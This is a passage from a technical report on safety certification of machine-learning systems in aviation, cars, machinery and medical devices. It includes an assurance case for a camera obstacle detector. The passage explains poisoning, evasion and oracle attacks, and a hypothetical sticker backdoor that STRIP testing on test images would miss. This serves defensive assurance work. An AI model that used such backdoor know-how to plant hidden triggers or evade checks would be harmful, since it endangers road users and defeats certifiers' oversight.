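Three objectives deal with attacks. Under IS-01, applicants identify security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety. These risks include poisoning, evasion (a small change to the input that causes a large change in the answer) and oracle attacks (sending many chosen inputs and studying the outputs, often to prepare another attack). Under IS-02, applicants document their countermeasures, and under IS-03 they show that the countermeasures work.

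EASA names STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning before a model enters service. It blends a picture with several others and compares the model's answers. For an ordinary picture, the answers vary with the blend. If they stay the same, a trigger in the picture may be controlling them. The maker of the detector would not find the backdoor by running STRIP only on its test pictures, because none of them contains the sticker. It would have to include the training pictures. It would also have to adapt the method, because STRIP was designed for classifiers and not for a detector whose backdoor makes an object disappear.

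EASA acknowledges that researchers are still studying machine learning security and that no commonly recognised protection has proved "effective in all cases". It expects the initial protection of a learned component to weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. Designers should therefore make the system fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. IS-03 is limited because applicants can test a countermeasure only against attacks they have identified, so approval depends on the fallback for any others.

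### Rules still in draft

EASA is preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025, it published the proposal NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA was moving towards such domain-specific requirements by September 2026.

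Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper came out on 3 June 2026. It covers level 3 systems, which may operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and calls Issue 3 the last concept paper in its current plan.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, but it is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion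 report on information security has the same status and date.

The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for A or B.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains why the agency starts from individual projects. Existing US rules require that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The FAA expects these rules to work for models that stay fixed after training, but it lacks an accepted way to show compliance, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. AI applications also differ so much that a single guideline on evidence might not suit them all, so the agency wants to learn from real products first.

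It also recommends starting with functions whose failure does little harm. A level D function is allowed to fail about once in 1,000 flight hours, so under the 3/p rule, 3,000 representative hours without a failure would support that rate. A level B function would need 30 million hours.

The best-known project is a level D cruise-level adviser from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the advice. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results. They then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, the FAA's document for settling new certification questions in a project. Although the network is only one part of a larger system, the FAA did not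 treat it more leniently.

Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, explained in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the company chose such a modest function to test the certification path. The adviser offered no new capability, and testing the path took over a year of work with the FAA. Approval of a finished product is a separate step.

The example is also easier than most for a reason unrelated to its assurance level. Collins has the slower algorithm, which can in principle calculate the right answer for any input, so it doesn't need people to label the data or contractors to supply it. EASA similarly allows the test data for a network that imitates a trusted model to come entirely from that model. The obstacle detector has no such reference, so the Collins agreement is weak evidence that a camera system could follow the same path.

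Each agency's approach has a drawback. EASA's applicants know in advance what to prepare, and the EU AI Act requires EASA to write rules anyway. But EASA set some objectives, such as the bounds for large networks, before anyone knew how to meet them. The FAA's demands come from a real product, but its agreement covers only that product, so the next company may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both agencies to publish more detailed papers on common uses, and warn that companies may otherwise have to do the certification work twice.

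The agencies also disagree about ED-324. EASA mainly worries about whether the document will be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers work and not enough on the model they deliver. It wants measurements of that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Integrity requires both kinds of evidence. The supplier's records might help to find the sticker backdoor, which measurements of the finished detector would miss. But even perfect records would not reveal a fault in the compiled program.

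### Cars, the EU AI Act, machinery and medical devices

Carmakers use several standards together. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification, adds requirements for learned components and defines a life cycle for datasets. It calls for an argument backed by evidence instead of a fixed list of tests, so two carmakers can rely on quite different evidence. These standards are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, including those in the EU.

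The EU AI Act, which applies across industries, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no error rates. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties apply to aircraft and cars only through each sector's own rules, which is why EASA wrote its proposal.

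A European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Once the EU formally recognises the finished version, providers who follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

In industry, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, is more flexible. It distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption.

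Medical regulators have the most experience approving learned models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised many models that analyse medical images, mostly through its ordinary medical device procedures.

| Field | Data | Platform | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EASA guidance | Traceable, representative, with independent test data | Conversion must preserve the model's properties | Identify attacks specific to AI and verify the countermeasures |
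| Cars | Dataset safety analysis and life cycle (ISO/PAS 8800) | Software methods and hardware metrics (ISO 26262) | Threat analysis from design to retirement (ISO/SAE 21434) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Resilience to errors and faults, for example through backups | Measures against poisoning and manipulated inputs, where appropriate |
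| Industrial machinery | Extra measures according to the type of AI (TR 5469) | Failure limits for each SIL (IEC 61508) | Security levels for control systems (IEC 62443) |
| Medical devices, United States | Evidence that the data represent the intended patients | Validated software and controlled changes | Plan for handling vulnerabilities, list of software components |

Only the platform column contains firm numbers, such as hardware failure rates. For data and security, the applicant mostly has to propose a limit and defend it.

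### An assurance case for the obstacle detector

Engineers make that defence in an assurance case, also called a safety case. For the detector, the top claim could be that, on motorways without roadworks, in dry weather and at up to 60 km/h, the detector misses at most one obstacle in 10,000, and the car hands over control or stops safely if it detects a fault. Four narrower claims support this top claim.

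| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are correct and represent the domain | Independent relabelling, test pictures from other places and dates, signed records | A mistake in the labelling rules, or poisoned pictures that look like ordinary errors |
| Each car computes what the engineers tested | Final tests on the car's own computer, a frozen program, test pictures with known outputs | A compiler bug that affects only rare scenes |
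| Random hardware faults rarely cause a miss | Error-correcting memory, checksums, fault injection | Faults in circuits that the injection did not cover |
| Only approved software and weights run | Secure start-up, signed updates, separate keys for each car, attempted break-ins by hired testers | A stolen signing key or a new kind of attack |

The data claim is the weakest, and simple arithmetic shows part of the problem. Suppose the detector finds all 30,000 labelled obstacles in the test. By the 3/p rule, it misses fewer than one labelled obstacle in 10,000. Independent people also search the test pictures and find that 3,000 randomly chosen obstacles all have a correct box, so fewer than one obstacle in 1,000 lacks one. The detector might miss every obstacle without a box, since detectors tend to ignore what their labellers ignored, and the test would not count these misses. The total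 miss rate is therefore at most

1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.0011,

or eleven times the claimed rate. To support the claim, the maker could allow one in 20,000 for each part, which would take 60,000 labelled obstacles without a miss and 60,000 independently checked ones without a labelling error. Each part has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 per cent.

The data claim also has no definitive reference to be checked against. Engineers can compare a program with the signed original and a faulty calculation with a correct one, but they can compare a label only with other people's judgement. If the sticker backdoor is in the weights, the other three claims can all be true, and every car would correctly compute the approved answer that the road is empty. The maker can reduce this risk by having a second company label a random share of each delivery from scratch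 and by giving the car a radar that can brake independently of the camera, but it cannot credibly quantify the remaining risk.

### Keeping an approval after a change

The case describes one version of the detector on one computer. EASA's concept paper sets out which evidence an applicant can keep after different kinds of changes.

| Change | New data | Training and tests of the trained model | Conversion and tests on the device |
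|---|---|---|---|
| Same function in a new place, such as another airport | Yes | Most objectives apply again | Nearly all apply again |
| New function | Yes | All apply again | All apply again |
| New version of the training software | No | All apply again | All apply again |
| New computer on board | No | Earlier evidence still counts | All apply again |

In every case, the applicant must confirm at the end that all the checks are complete. If the detector's maker followed the same scheme when changing chips, it could keep its labelled pictures and training records but would have to repeat the conversion, timing measurements and final tests. The list covers only how developers build and test the model. The maker has to review the security analysis separately, because a new chip may have a different weakness in its memory or start-up program.

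The FAA lets designers collect data in service and use them to retrain a model, but each new version must go through safety assurance again, which the FAA recognises limits how often they can update. EASA also warns that a test set may no longer be valid once developers have used its results to improve the data or the training. If the maker released a new version every month and needed 60,000 new obstacles each time, it would have to label 720,000 a year for testing alone.

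At the panel Evans describes, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation said there should be a middle way between fixed models and models that learn by themselves. Regulators and industry still have to define it, and he called safe updating the next big question.

In the US, the maker of a medical device can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test each one, and what risks it could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new application. This suits retraining on more images from the same type of scanner, but it doesn't help with an urgent security patch that nobody planned.

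UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have a system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must check whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority.

Evidence can also become invalid even when nobody has changed the system. EASA wants applicants to decide in advance which operational data to record, which values to watch and at what threshold to act. They can then repeat the original safety assessment with figures measured in service. They must also protect these records against corruption, because a corrupted log could hide the drift they are looking for.

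### How security evidence ages

Safety assessments of ordinary components stay valid for years because physics doesn't change, but attackers improve, and their costs can fall sharply. The TEE.fail attack on protected servers, for example, cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. Anyone who had dismissed the attack as too expensive had to revise their safety case, even though the servers had not changed.

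AI could also reduce the expertise needed for an attack. Suppose a carmaker's security analysis assumes that only a rare team of experts could break into the network that holds its training data, its build computers and its update servers. That assumption would fail if an AI model could do most of the experts' work.

The effect on an existing security analysis is easy to trace. An example scale in ISO/SAE 21434 gives an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Suppose that in 2025 analysts expected an attack on the update server to take several experts up to six months. That scores 17 points for time and 8 for expertise, and if the attack needs nothing else special, the total is

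17 + 8 = 25,

which counts as very low feasibility. If they now believe that one proficient person with an AI model could do it within a week, the score falls to 1 + 3 = 4, which counts as high. The server, the car and the harm an attack could do are the same as before, but a risk that the maker had accepted may now need new protection.

A security claim therefore needs a date and a list of its assumptions about attackers. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks they have monitored and whether their protections still work. If attacks become much easier between reports, the next one comes too late. The carmaker can set triggers for an earlier review, such as a new memory attack on its type of chip or a new AI model that beats a test its own network once passed. It should also hire testers who use the latest AI models, because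 a failed break-in attempt is evidence only about attackers with the tools available at the time.
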